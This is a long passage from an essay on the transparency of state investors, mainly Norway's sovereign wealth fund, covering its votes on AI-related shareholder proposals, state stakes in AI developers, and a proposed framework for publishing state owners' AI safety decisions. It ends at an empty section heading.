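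People care most about getting the result they want. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 participants on AI systems that allocate resources, a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than transparency did. A well-written explanation of why the fund kept its investments in Israel is therefore unlikely to persuade a Norwegian who wants it to sell them.

Participants in these studies mostly read an explanation without hearing from anyone who disputed it. When NBIM explains a vote, ACCR or Framtiden i våre hender may dispute the explanation within days, so giving reasons could well have less effect in real life.

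### Trust, deception and the power to punish

The weak results are consistent with what the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She observed that institutions had become much more open without becoming more trusted. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did, and that openness doesn't necessarily prevent deception, because people who know the public will read their words may write evasively. She later added that publishing information doesn't communicate it unless the audience can understand and assess it.

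In Norway, Tangen's promise of more formal text messages and NBIM's terse page on BP give this some support. But if published reasons are evasive or unreadable, that is a case for improving them. A fund's mandate could require it to address the particular proposal, and an auditor could compare the published reason with the internal papers.

Trust may also be the wrong goal. DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* points out that the designers of checks and balances started from distrust of those in power. O'Neill herself wanted people to place their trust well, not simply trust more. Koreans who trusted their pension fund less after learning how it had decided on the Samsung merger were better informed than before.

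Jonathan Fox, an American political scientist, raised a different objection in a 2007 article on transparency and accountability. Some disclosure never reveals how an institution really behaves. Disclosure that does might make the institution answer for its conduct, but Fox distinguished this from being able to punish it or make it repair the harm. Punishment requires a body with the power to impose it, and shame is a weak substitute because it works only on people who can feel it.

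The Samsung case fits Fox's distinction well, since the punishment came from the courts and not from publishing the vote. Bauhr, Grimes and Harring (2010) similarly observe in *Seeing the State* that researchers seldom examine the assumptions behind how transparency is supposed to produce accountability through citizens. Citizens have to notice the information, understand it, care about it and have some way to act on it.

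A defender of disclosure could reply that bodies with the power to punish need information too. Parliament can't question the Bank about a vote it has never heard of. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence. This reply is strongest where a body can act on the information. Norway's finance committee can summon the people who run the fund, but a worker at one of its companies abroad has no comparable forum.

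### Do Norwegians trust their fund?

Norway's trust surveys contain little about the fund. Arendalsuka's *Tillitsbarometeret 2025* (2025), a poll of 1,000 people for an annual political festival, covers 12 kinds of institution, from parliament and the police to social media, but not the fund or the central bank. In DFØ's *Innbyggerundersøkelsen 2026* (2025), a government agency's survey of about 16,000 people in September and October 2025, 57 percent trusted the government and 58 percent trusted parliament. The OECD found that 48 percent of Norwegians had high or moderately high trust in the national government in 2023, above the average for its members.

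In a reputation survey that Norges Bank commissioned in 2010, both the general public and people who dealt with the bank professionally considered it sound and independent. But the survey covered the central bank as a whole, which also sets interest rates, and it predates most of the disclosure at issue.

A survey showing high trust in the fund would not show whether disclosure had caused it. Norwegians might trust the fund anyway, because they trust their institutions more than most people do and the fund has made them rich. The government expected it to pay for about 24 percent of the 2025 budget. Trust could also lead to disclosure, because an institution that people already trust can publish its mistakes at less risk.

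Asking people whether they find the fund open wouldn't solve the problem. Ripamonti warns that many studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, which can inflate the connection between them. Someone who likes the fund will probably call it both open and trustworthy, even if they have never seen its published votes.

Changes in trust over time can also mislead. NBIM began publishing its votes before meetings in 2021, and according to DFØ, trust in parliament and the government clearly fell between 2021 and 2023. It would be unreasonable to attribute either that fall or the partial recovery by 2025 to the published votes.

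The suspension of November 2025 might have been a useful test if someone had asked Norwegians the same questions about the fund before and after it, although the quarrel over Israel could also have caused a drop in trust. A better test would be to show randomly chosen Norwegians the same exclusion with the Council's full reasoning, a short statement from the Bank, or no reasons.

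## What is disclosed today about state shareholdings in AI companies?

Norway's fund is the easiest state investor in AI to check. It owns shares in the big listed technology companies, publishes its votes at their meetings, and has published what it expects of companies that develop or use AI. Far less is public about the state funds that have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develop some of the most advanced models.

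### What NBIM expects

NBIM published its position on AI, *Responsible artificial intelligence* by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, on August 15, 2023. NBIM holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. Boards should have expertise that matches the company's risks, and should weigh the competitive pressure to deploy new technology against the dangers to people and wider society. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should give auditors, regulators or other trusted outsiders the information to verify them. Systems that could pose especially severe risks need additional controls. Independent parties should also verify and regularly audit AI systems and risk procedures.

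The fund also wants governments to regulate AI. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that clear safety standards and certainty about liability would benefit a long-term investor with shares in thousands of companies.

Much of this could apply to the safety of the most powerful models, but the text doesn't specify which risks count as severe, what a company should do before releasing a model, or how NBIM will vote if a board falls short. A director who sits on six boards can predict NBIM's vote from its guidelines, but a board that never lets outsiders audit its models has no guidance that definite.

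The position also has a lower status than NBIM's formal expectations of companies. NBIM's *Expectation documents* lists eight of these, on subjects from climate change to tax, but none specifically about AI. One of the eight, *Consumer interests*, has a short passage on responsible AI that refers readers to the 2023 text.

### Seventeen proposals, two explanations

The table covers 17 AI-related shareholder proposals at five meetings. It includes two on privacy and human rights because they concerned how customers use a company's AI and cloud services. The boards opposed all 17. The last column gives the votes in favour where they appear in one of three sources: Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026); *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings; or Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*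 (2026).

| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | NBIM's vote | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on data centers and climate commitments | Against | 20.1% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | Against | – |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on unethical use of outside data to develop AI | Against | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship in generative AI | Against | – |
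| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | Against | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Human rights assessment, including customers' misuse of AI | Against | Over 26% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centers and climate commitments | Against | 18.4% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Against | 10.2% |
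| Meta, May 2026 | Report on data centers and climate commitments | Against | 6.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on data protection in AI chatbots | For | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | Against | 7.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Against | 1.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data privacy | For | 6.0% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% |
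| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Against | 12.2% |

NBIM supported three of the 17 proposals and gave the same explanation for all three. It said that a board should account for material sustainability risks, and that NBIM may back a reasonable request for disclosure if the company's reporting doesn't meet its needs. It also gave a single explanation for opposing the other 14, saying that the company "does not appear to have significant gaps" in managing or reporting the risk. Neither explanation mentions anything a particular company had done.

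This makes it hard to compare the votes with the 2023 position. For example, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) thinks boards should be accountable for AI, yet at Alphabet it opposed making the audit committee formally responsible for overseeing it. NBIM may have had a good reason, since Alphabet had set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which its board cited in opposing the proposal. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors worried about overloading audit committees. But the new committee met only once in 2025, so a critic could question whether it had closed the gap in oversight. NBIM doesn't mention the committee in its explanation of the vote.

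NBIM also thinks companies should be able to explain how they trained their systems, but it opposed reports on AI data at all four companies. It wants independent verification of AI systems, but it voted against an outside assessment at Amazon and for one at Alphabet. Readers have to guess why, though one possible reason is that Amazon's existing reports on human rights were better than Alphabet's on misinformation.

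In one case Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) changed its reason for a vote without changing the vote. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, it voted against a proposal for a report on AI tools for oil and gas, saying the proposal did not address a material risk or an important issue for the sector. A year later it voted against a proposal with the same title, saying Microsoft had no significant gaps in managing or reporting "the relevant sustainability risk". NBIM may have decided in the meantime that the risk was material, or someone may have picked a different paragraph to explain the vote without any change in NBIM's view.

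### When governments are the customers

Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) describes the Alphabet proposal on "customer data privacy" as a call for openness about the risks when governments use Google's cloud and AI technology. Zevin Asset Management led the group of more than 40 investors behind it, who together held less than 1 percent of Alphabet's shares. According to Fortune, the campaign gained momentum when NBIM announced its support before the meeting. The proposal still got only 6 percent of the vote.

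Six months earlier, NBIM had opposed a similar proposal asking Microsoft to assess whether its human rights checks were working. The proposal's supporters wanted to know if customers such as armed forces were using Microsoft's AI and cloud services to commit abuses. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigns for the proposal, points to a review in which Microsoft found that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. At the same meeting, NBIM did support a request for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

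NBIM owned enough of Microsoft for its vote on the human rights assessment to matter. Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that in June 2025 the fund held 1.35 percent of the company, worth $50 billion, and was its eighth-largest shareholder. Excluding NBIM's shares, more than a quarter of the votes favoured the assessment. A new version comes to a vote on December 8, 2026. Its filers together own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million for the previous version.

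These proposals raise the question about general-purpose products that Norway's Caterpillar decision left open. The public can see two conflicting votes on that question, each with a standard explanation.

### What the votes leave out

None of the 17 proposals were about how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it would delay a model's release, or how it would keep control of a system that misbehaved. NBIM's record therefore gives little indication of how it would vote on those questions. This is partly because shareholders can vote only on what somebody proposes, and the groups that file proposals have mostly chosen other subjects.

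Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) holds boards accountable for AI, so it could also use director elections to express a view on AI safety. It supported all ten of Alphabet's directors and all of Amazon's. At Meta, it withheld its vote from one director, John Elkann, citing time commitments and attendance. At Microsoft, it opposed Satya Nadella because he is both chairman and chief executive. NBIM did not link any of these votes to AI.

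Other investors have also become less willing to support AI proposals. Glass Lewis found that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, although the mix of proposals changed from year to year. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) excludes the votes of company insiders and reports higher support. Of 18 AI proposals put to a vote at American companies in the 2025 season, eight won more than 20 percent of independent votes and five won more than 30 percent.

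Investors may soon have fewer such votes to publish. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The commission's staff agreed in five cases, the filers withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

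The commission has since proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting proposals for now. If other companies stop accepting them, NBIM's voting record could contain almost no votes on AI, even if NBIM publishes every vote it casts.

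### Ten votes for one share

At Alphabet and Meta, outside shareholders can't win a vote that the founders oppose. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Class B makes up 6.9 percent of all shares but has 58.9 percent of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold enough Class B shares to control about 53 percent of the votes. At Meta, the founder has 60.8 percent of the votes.

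Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how outsiders voted. It assumes that every Class B share voted with the board, and removes those votes:

outside support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − Class B votes)

A proposal to give every share one vote failed, with 3.85 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 31 percent, in favor. Without the 8.36 billion Class B votes, support would have been about 96 percent. On the same basis, support would have been 38 percent for the proposal on AI training data, 29 percent for the one on misinformation and 19 percent for the one on privacy.

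The analysis calls this method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it gives the highest possible estimate of outside support. Directors and executives own 92 percent of Class B, and some of the other holders may have abstained or voted in favour. True outside support could be lower, though hardly by enough to change the result on equal voting. Even by this estimate, none of the AI proposals had the support of a majority of outside shareholders, so the share structure isn't the only reason they failed.

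The founders' votes also protect directors. John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won 85 percent of all votes in 2026, but perhaps as little as 54 percent of outside shareholders' votes. At an ordinary company, that much opposition would be a serious warning. The evidence that NBIM's announcements can push directors out comes from many kinds of companies, and the effect is probably weaker where a founder can keep a director on the board.

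NBIM voted for equal voting rights at both companies. It also supported a proposal that Meta publish its vote results by share class. Glass Lewis says that proposal won nearly a majority, apparently among outside shareholders. Publishing results this way would be a modest reform, but it would replace estimates like these with actual counts, and a state fund that can't win a vote could at least show how many other owners agreed with it.

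### State funds in the private developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised their early money privately, so the public knows about their state investors mostly from funding announcements. In December 2024, xAI named Qatar's and Oman's sovereign wealth funds among the investors in a $6 billion round, along with MGX, a technology investor backed by the Abu Dhabi state. MGX had joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round that October. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, it named the Qatari fund and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. These lists show that a fund took part, but not how much it owns or what the company promised it.

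*The Rights You Actually Bought* (2026), a Universal Asset Owners newsletter for large investors, reports an outside estimate that GIC holds about $6.3 billion of Anthropic's shares. GIC has never confirmed the figure. If a fund doesn't confirm the size of its stake, the public has little chance of learning how the fund uses it.

GIC has a second connection to Anthropic through Theseus Infrastructure, a company the two announced with Macquarie Asset Management in August 2026. Theseus will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own it. The partners didn't disclose how the owners will divide the shares, who appoints the directors, which decisions need the investors' consent, or what happens if Anthropic can't pay the rent.

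A landlord's rights could matter for safety because an AI developer depends on computing power, and a lease could in theory let the owner cut off a tenant under certain conditions. There is no sign that GIC wants such a power or would use it to influence Anthropic's conduct. An ordinary lease would mostly deal with money, but outsiders can't check the terms.

Universal Asset Owners observes that as investors move from listed shares to private deals, their rights tend to become more specific and possibly stronger, while public information about those rights almost disappears. U.S. Steel's golden share is a partial exception, since the company's charter lists the president's vetoes. No comparable public document sets out what GIC can do at Theseus.

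### What a stock market listing changes

xAI became the first of the three developers to reach the stock market when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, listed its shares on June 12, 2026. Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX that February. In August, NBIM disclosed a SpaceX holding for the first time, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The Allocation Nobody Made* (2026).

NBIM publishes its share of the votes in each company next to its share of the ownership, which few other investors do. At the end of June it owned 1.28 percent of the chipmaker Nvidia and had 1.28 percent of the votes. In SpaceX it owned 0.05 percent but had only 0.01 percent of the votes. SpaceX also has shares with ten votes each, and Musk controls 82.4 percent of all votes. Because he has a majority, stock exchange rules don't require most of the company's directors to be independent.

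The holding probably reflects SpaceX's place in the market index NBIM follows more than any judgement about Musk or xAI. NBIM's officials declined to answer Reuters' questions about how SpaceX is run, but Smith Ihenacho said in the same interview, in August 2026, that she was worried about shareholder rights in the United States, Britain, Europe and Hong Kong.

A listing gave Norwegians a public record of their stake in xAI's owner, but almost no power over that company. If OpenAI and Anthropic list, they will have to publish their charters, their largest shareholders and the results of shareholder votes. Any special rights that a state fund kept after the listing would be much harder to hide. But the listing would not oblige the fund to explain how it used those rights, and its conversations with the company would stay as private as before.

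### American proposals for public ownership

The US government may become a much larger owner of AI companies than any of these funds. A plan for government ownership could easily redistribute AI's economic gains without strengthening public oversight. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership would achieve each aim.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. The proposal is mainly about the financial gains. Anthropic has also raised the idea of national funds with stakes in AI. Such a fund could pay dividends for decades without casting a controversial vote.

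That summer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with Trump administration officials and proposed giving the government shares, reportedly 5 percent. Wu cites the Financial Times for the meeting. As with Intel and U.S. Steel, the government's influence would depend more on the deal's terms than on the percentage, and the public could judge that influence only if the two sides published the terms.

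Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed a much more ambitious bill, S. 4825, which would require large AI companies to hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, defines AI companies to include developers, data center businesses and makers of advanced robots with at least $200 million a year in related sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, so that the public received shares only in that part.

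A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, which would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. One member would have expertise in AI safety, and others would represent labour, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

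On paper, the commission would have a clearer mandate than the officials who hold the government's Intel shares. A statute would establish it, its goals would be public, and elected politicians would choose its members. The commissioners would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

The summary describes no duty for commission members, once in office, to publish votes, give reasons for them or report to Congress. The only reporting duty it describes is for customers, who must tell the tax authorities if they buy more than $25 million of AI services. This helps the authorities find companies that owe the tax. The summary may leave out details of the bill, but it presents the commission as a democratic body without explaining how citizens would learn what it had done.

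Existing law would fill part of this gap. The commission would probably be a federal agency, so people could request its papers under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal open-meetings law also covers agencies run by a group whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. But both laws have exemptions that could cover many discussions about an unreleased model.

The five goals can also conflict. Suppose a developer wanted to release a model that some experts considered dangerous. Blocking the release might protect public safety but harm the developer's finances. The commission could defend blocking or allowing it by citing one of the goals. Unless it published its reasons, outsiders could not tell how it had weighed the goals.

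The public would also have a financial interest in the decision. The fund would distribute 5 percent of its value every year, enough at first to pay each American more than $1,000. If delaying a model made the shares fall, these payments could fall too. The commission might then prefer not to publicize a delay that protected the people it represents but reduced their payments.

A voting record might not reveal much about the decision to release a model, because shareholders don't normally vote on it. Management makes that decision, under a board that the shareholders elect. According to the summary, the commission would use its shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". With half of the votes, it could have a large say in who sits on the board, and management would take a phone call from a commission member very seriously. As with the Norwegian state's stake in Equinor, the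 most important influence would probably come before any formal vote.

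## Could a state owner publish its AI safety decisions?

A government that owns part of an AI developer could publish far more about its safety decisions than the state funds invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do today. How much more depends on the kind of decision. A shareholder vote is easier to publish because it happens on a known date and concerns a proposal that anyone can read, whereas a minister's phone call after an accident can be published only if someone records it.

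### Five kinds of decision

The table below is a proposal and doesn't describe any existing system, though parts of it copy the practice of Norway's fund.

| Decision | What to publish | When | Who publishes it | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a safety proposal | The vote, the number of votes cast and a reason specific to the proposal | Ten days before the meeting | The body that casts the vote | Confidential test results |
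| Election of a director | The vote, and whether safety was the reason | Ten days before the meeting | The body that casts the vote | Board papers and unproven allegations |
| Veto over a model release | The use or threat of the veto, the legal power and the type of risk | The fact within a day, the reasons within 30 days | The responsible minister | Anything that would help someone reproduce the danger |
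| Private engagement after an incident | Who met, when and about what; later, what the state asked for and got | Meetings every quarter, the rest when the case closes or after a year | The body that manages the shares | Security flaws the company hasn't fixed |
| Sale of the stake | The price, and whether safety was a reason | After the last share is sold | The body that manages the shares | The plan to sell, until the sale is complete |

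Votes on directors need a stated reason more than most votes do, because investors oppose directors on many grounds. NBIM voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he holds two posts, but someone who saw only the word "Against" might have thought the vote was about AI. A government can also ruin a director's career by publicly accusing them of neglecting safety, so it should first show the director a draft of its reasons, as the Council on Ethics did with companies.

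For vetoes, the definition of a decision matters most. At Granite City a threat was apparently enough, so a rule limited to formal vetoes would not have covered it. A better rule would apply whenever an official tells the company that a veto is possible.

Unless a state explains why it sold its shares in an AI developer, the public can't tell whether the reason was safety or money. Norway's fund used to give its reasons only after it had sold, so that the announcement wouldn't lower the price it got, and a state could do the same. If the developer is a private company, the state's contract may require it to keep the buyer's name and the price confidential, but it could still publish why it sold.

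### A hypothetical vote on a safety audit

In a hypothetical case, a state holds 10 percent of the votes in a listed AI developer. A shareholder proposes that the company let an outside auditor examine its safety tests before each major release. Other shareholders with 44 percent of all votes support the proposal, and the rest, with 46 percent, oppose it.

A stake of this size is realistic. The US government holds 9.9 percent of Intel, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

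The state's three options lead to these results:

| The state's choice | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the audit | 54% | 46% | Passes |
| Votes against | 44% | 56% | Fails |
| Doesn't vote | 48.9% of votes cast | 51.1% of votes cast | Fails |

The state should also have to explain an abstention (the last row), because an official who wanted to stop the audit without opposing it could leave the state's shares unvoted.

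An early announcement could matter as much as the vote. Suppose it raised other shareholders' support for the audit by 2.8 percentage points, the effect that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found for NBIM. Support among those shareholders would rise from 48.9 to 51.7 percent, or 46.5 percent of all votes. The audit would then have a majority if the state's votes were left out of the count. This is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from a different fund and a different type of proposal.

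Now suppose that a founder who opposes the audit holds 60 percent of the votes. The state still has 10 percent, and the remaining 30 percent split in the same proportions as before:

support = 10 + 30 × (44 ÷ 90) ≈ 24.7 percent of all votes

The audit proposal fails by three to one, although shareholders other than the founder would have supported it by 62 percent to 38. If the company doesn't publish the result by type of holder, the state can at least publish its own vote and the size of its holding, which would help outsiders estimate that breakdown more accurately.

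How a state acquires its shares can change this arithmetic. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) discusses a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz under which companies would issue free shares to the public in proportion to their existing share classes. If a state received 10 percent of every class this way, a founder who started with 60 percent of the votes would still have 54 percent. The state would need just over a sixth of every class to bring the founder below half of the votes.

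A state that can't win the vote may still be able to get the audit in other ways if it buys the company's services, licenses its exports or lends it money. The public would learn little from the voting record at the founder's company, and should ask what officials said to the founder.

### What the state could publish about it

The drafts in this part are also invented. They show how specific an owner could be without giving away a secret.

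An ownership policy would come first, before the state used any of its rights, and the legislature would approve it. In outline:

- The state owns the shares for a named purpose, and puts public safety before returns if the two conflict.
- One minister is responsible. Only listed officials may speak to the company on the state's behalf as a shareholder.
- The state supports outside safety audits if the auditor is independent, can test the model directly and will publish a summary.
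- If the board ignores a majority vote for an audit, the state will oppose the chair at the next election.
- A public register records every use of a veto and every threat to use one.
- The state may keep a reason secret only on a listed ground and until a stated date.

Ten days before the meeting, the state would publish a notice:

> The state will cast its votes, 10 percent of the total, for the audit proposal. Officials discussed the proposal with the company in March and April. The government also buys the company's services and is considering its application for an export licence. This notice explains our vote. We are not asking other shareholders to vote the same way.

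The reason would appear with it:

> The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside it has checked the tests on its last two models. The board argues that an audit would duplicate its internal review, but the internal reviewers report to the executives who decide when to release a model. We would have opposed the proposal if it had required the company to publish its test questions.

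A critic could dispute nearly every sentence of this reason, for example by showing that a university did check one of the models or that the internal review has since moved to a board committee. The last sentence also makes it easier to predict the state's next vote. Readers can't dispute NBIM's standard explanations of its AI votes in this way or use them to predict its next vote.

### Bovens's questions

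Under the draft policy, a named minister explains the state owner's decisions, which helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many officials and committees contribute to a public decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. Bovens suggests that the highest official could answer for everyone, or that each person could answer for their own part. The draft policy uses both methods, since it makes the minister responsible and limits who may speak to the company.

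The drafts are weaker on who the minister must explain decisions to. A notice on a website isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so the state would also have to send its notices to a legislative committee with a duty to review them. The committee would have the power to summon and question the minister and to see the internal papers.

The committee needs standards to judge by. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, add these standards to the questions to ask about any accountability arrangement. They matter because a financial auditor might approve of a vote that a safety expert would condemn. The policy partly settles which standard applies by ranking safety above returns, but the committee and the minister could still disagree about whether a particular model was safe.

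The hardest question is what happens if the committee disapproves of a vote, because nobody can take it back after the meeting. The committee could criticize the minister or ask the legislature to change the policy. It might also act earlier. Bovens treats accountability as coming after the event, but he notes that parliamentary committees sometimes make ministers explain their position before a meeting of EU governments, and change it if the explanation isn't convincing. He cites Denmark's European affairs committee as a very active example. A committee with ten days' notice of a shareholder vote could work similarly.

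### Secret findings

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. If the government blocked a model for giving useful help with making a pathogen, publishing the details could show other people what to try. Even a vague explanation would reveal that the model was worth stealing.

Governments can often publish the type of risk without the method. AI developers already publish summaries of dangerous-capability tests without revealing the questions, so a government could hardly claim that every mention of such a test is too dangerous. This approach works for most votes, but not when the existence of a danger is itself secret. In those cases, the government would have to delay publication or let a smaller group check its reasons.

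### Inside information and securities law

Shareholders in American companies can generally explain their votes in public without falling under the rules on proxy solicitation, which cover attempts to get other shareholders' votes. Under eCFR's *§ 240.14a-1 Definitions*, a shareholder who isn't otherwise soliciting votes may announce how it will vote and why in a speech, press release, newspaper or similar publication. Asking others to vote the same way could count as solicitation, which is why the draft notice ends as it does.

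The promise to oppose the chair is riskier. An investor with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must report its holding to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can use a short form, Schedule 13G, if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Staff Publishes New C&DIs on Types of Shareholder Engagement*, guidance issued by the SEC's staff in February 2025 generally lets an investor using the short form tell managers what it thinks and how this may affect its votes. The investor may lose the short form if it also pressures them to do something specific.

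Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026) notes that the staff's own example of such pressure is making support for a director depend on a change of policy. Further guidance, on September 2, 2026, was less strict about explanations. An investor that answers a company's question about a past vote is less likely to look as if it is seeking influence, and an investor may contact a company to clarify its public statements. The staff still look at all the circumstances, including who asked for the meeting.

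These rules discourage private investors from publishing firm conditions, but they should concern a state less. An investor that can no longer use the short form has to file Schedule 13D, where it must disclose its plans for the company. This takes more work but gives the public more information, so citizens might well prefer their government to file it.

The US government may not have to file either form. According to the text on govinfo, the Securities Exchange Act doesn't apply to a federal department, or to its officials acting in their official capacity, unless a provision specifically names them. Read literally, this exemption removes a legal obstacle to the government publishing its reasons, but it also lets the government withhold plans that a private owner of a tenth of the company would have to disclose. The exemption doesn't cover Norway's fund or other foreign state investors.

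Inside information is a bigger obstacle than the rules on solicitation. Suppose the company shows the state unpublished test results that will probably delay its next model and lower its share price. If the state sold its shares first, it would be trading on information that other investors lacked. If it cited the results in its notice, it would reveal them before the company did. American rules on fair disclosure let a company share inside information with a shareholder who agrees to keep it confidential, but that agreement would prevent the shareholder from publishing its reasons.

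The state could often avoid the problem by basing its vote on public evidence, as the draft reason does. It could also keep the officials who receive confidential test results apart from those who vote and trade. When neither is possible, it can ask the company to publish the information before the meeting. If the company refuses, the state should at least announce that part of its reason is confidential and name the committee that has seen it.

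### Decisions within hours

A government might learn on a Friday evening that a developer plans to release a dangerous model the next morning. The government wouldn't have time to consult anybody or write a careful explanation, and a duty to do so might make it hesitate.

A duty to publish can start after the decision. The minister could block a release, announce the next day that the government had used its veto, and publish the reasons within a month. Someone should record the reasons when the decision is made, because a minister who writes them down four weeks later will know how it turned out. British ministers used their steel powers similarly in 2025, acting first and reporting to Parliament afterwards.

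### Formulaic reasons

Officials who have to explain every decision will soon start reusing one explanation that is general enough to fit all of them. The voting records of Norway's fund contain plenty of evidence for this, and lawyers will encourage the habit because a vague reason is harder to challenge.

NBIM can point to its 108,000 votes a year as an excuse for not writing a proper reason for each one. A state with shares in one or two AI developers would face perhaps a few dozen votes a year, most of them routine, so it could write a proper reason for each safety decision. The policy could require every reason to name a fact about the case and a change that would have reversed the decision. An auditor could then compare some of the published reasons with the internal papers. A determined minister could still write a false reason, but would have to get it into the internal papers too.

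### Influence that stays private

Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, describe how easily an official can avoid this kind of disclosure. They wrote after the US government had taken large stakes in carmakers and banks. They point out that a suggestion to a chief executive at a cocktail party carries a different weight when the government controls 30 to 80 percent of the company's shares. Interfering through share ownership is also less politically risky because fewer people notice it.

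A register of meetings would include only what officials chose to enter. In the Intel case, the company's own notes revealed what David Shapiro had said. According to Stan, Shapiro also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A government could improve the register by requiring the company to keep its own record of every conversation with the state and give it to the auditor. An official who left a threat out of the register would then risk the auditor finding it in the company's record.

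Some influence would still go undisclosed, especially if the company was happy to cooperate and neither side wanted a record. A published policy can't prevent that, but it would make an unrecorded request a breach of the rules, which a dissatisfied employee or a later government could expose.

### Retaliation

Companies and foreign governments can punish a state owner for publishing its decisions. A developer might stop sharing test results with a state that criticized it publicly, or move its most sensitive work to a country with less scrutiny. Norway suspended its ethics recommendations partly because it feared the consequences of applying its published reasoning to much larger American companies.

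A fixed rule helps a little, since the owner can reply that it treats every company the same. A state can also write its right to safety information into the shareholder agreement, so the company can't withdraw it in retaliation. Neither measure would have done much for Norway, which owned small stakes in companies whose home government was far more powerful. The risk of retaliation is therefore a stronger argument against publication by a foreign minority investor such as GIC or NBIM than by a government that owns shares in a domestic developer.

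### A state that regulates and profits

A government that owns shares in an AI developer makes money when the developer's models sell. If the state owned a tenth of a $500 billion company and a delayed release lowered the company's value by 2 percent, the state would lose $1 billion on paper. The same government might also be responsible for deciding whether the model was safe.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that under such ownership, companies are more likely to influence the government than the government is to influence them. Its example is Norway, where the state's dependence on oil companies has supposedly held back climate policy. The example is weaker than it looks, because Norway's oil money comes mainly from taxing production and owning Norwegian fields and Equinor, not from the fund's shares in foreign oil companies.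 But this also means a government can become dependent on an industry by taxing it, so selling the shares wouldn't fully solve the problem.

Other shareholders also have less protection against the state than against a private owner. Kahan and Rock imagine a Treasury that controls both a carmaker and a finance company, and makes the finance company lend to the carmaker's customers on generous terms. If a private investor did this, the finance company's other shareholders could ask a Delaware court to decide whether the deal was fair. But the federal government has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only where it has consented, and only in federal court. A government that used one AI developer to help another could rely on the same immunity.

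Disclosure can't remove the conflict of interest, but it can make it easier to see, which is why the draft notice lists the government's contracts and pending licences. Keeping ownership and regulation apart, as the OECD advises, would do more to reduce the conflict. Avi-Yonah argues that stakes created by Congress would be more accountable and transparent, and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Tierney contrasts the improvised American stakes with Norway's and Singapore's funds, which have a basis in legislation. A statute is a good start, but Norway's didn't keep the Council's assessments public.

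### Delay and redaction

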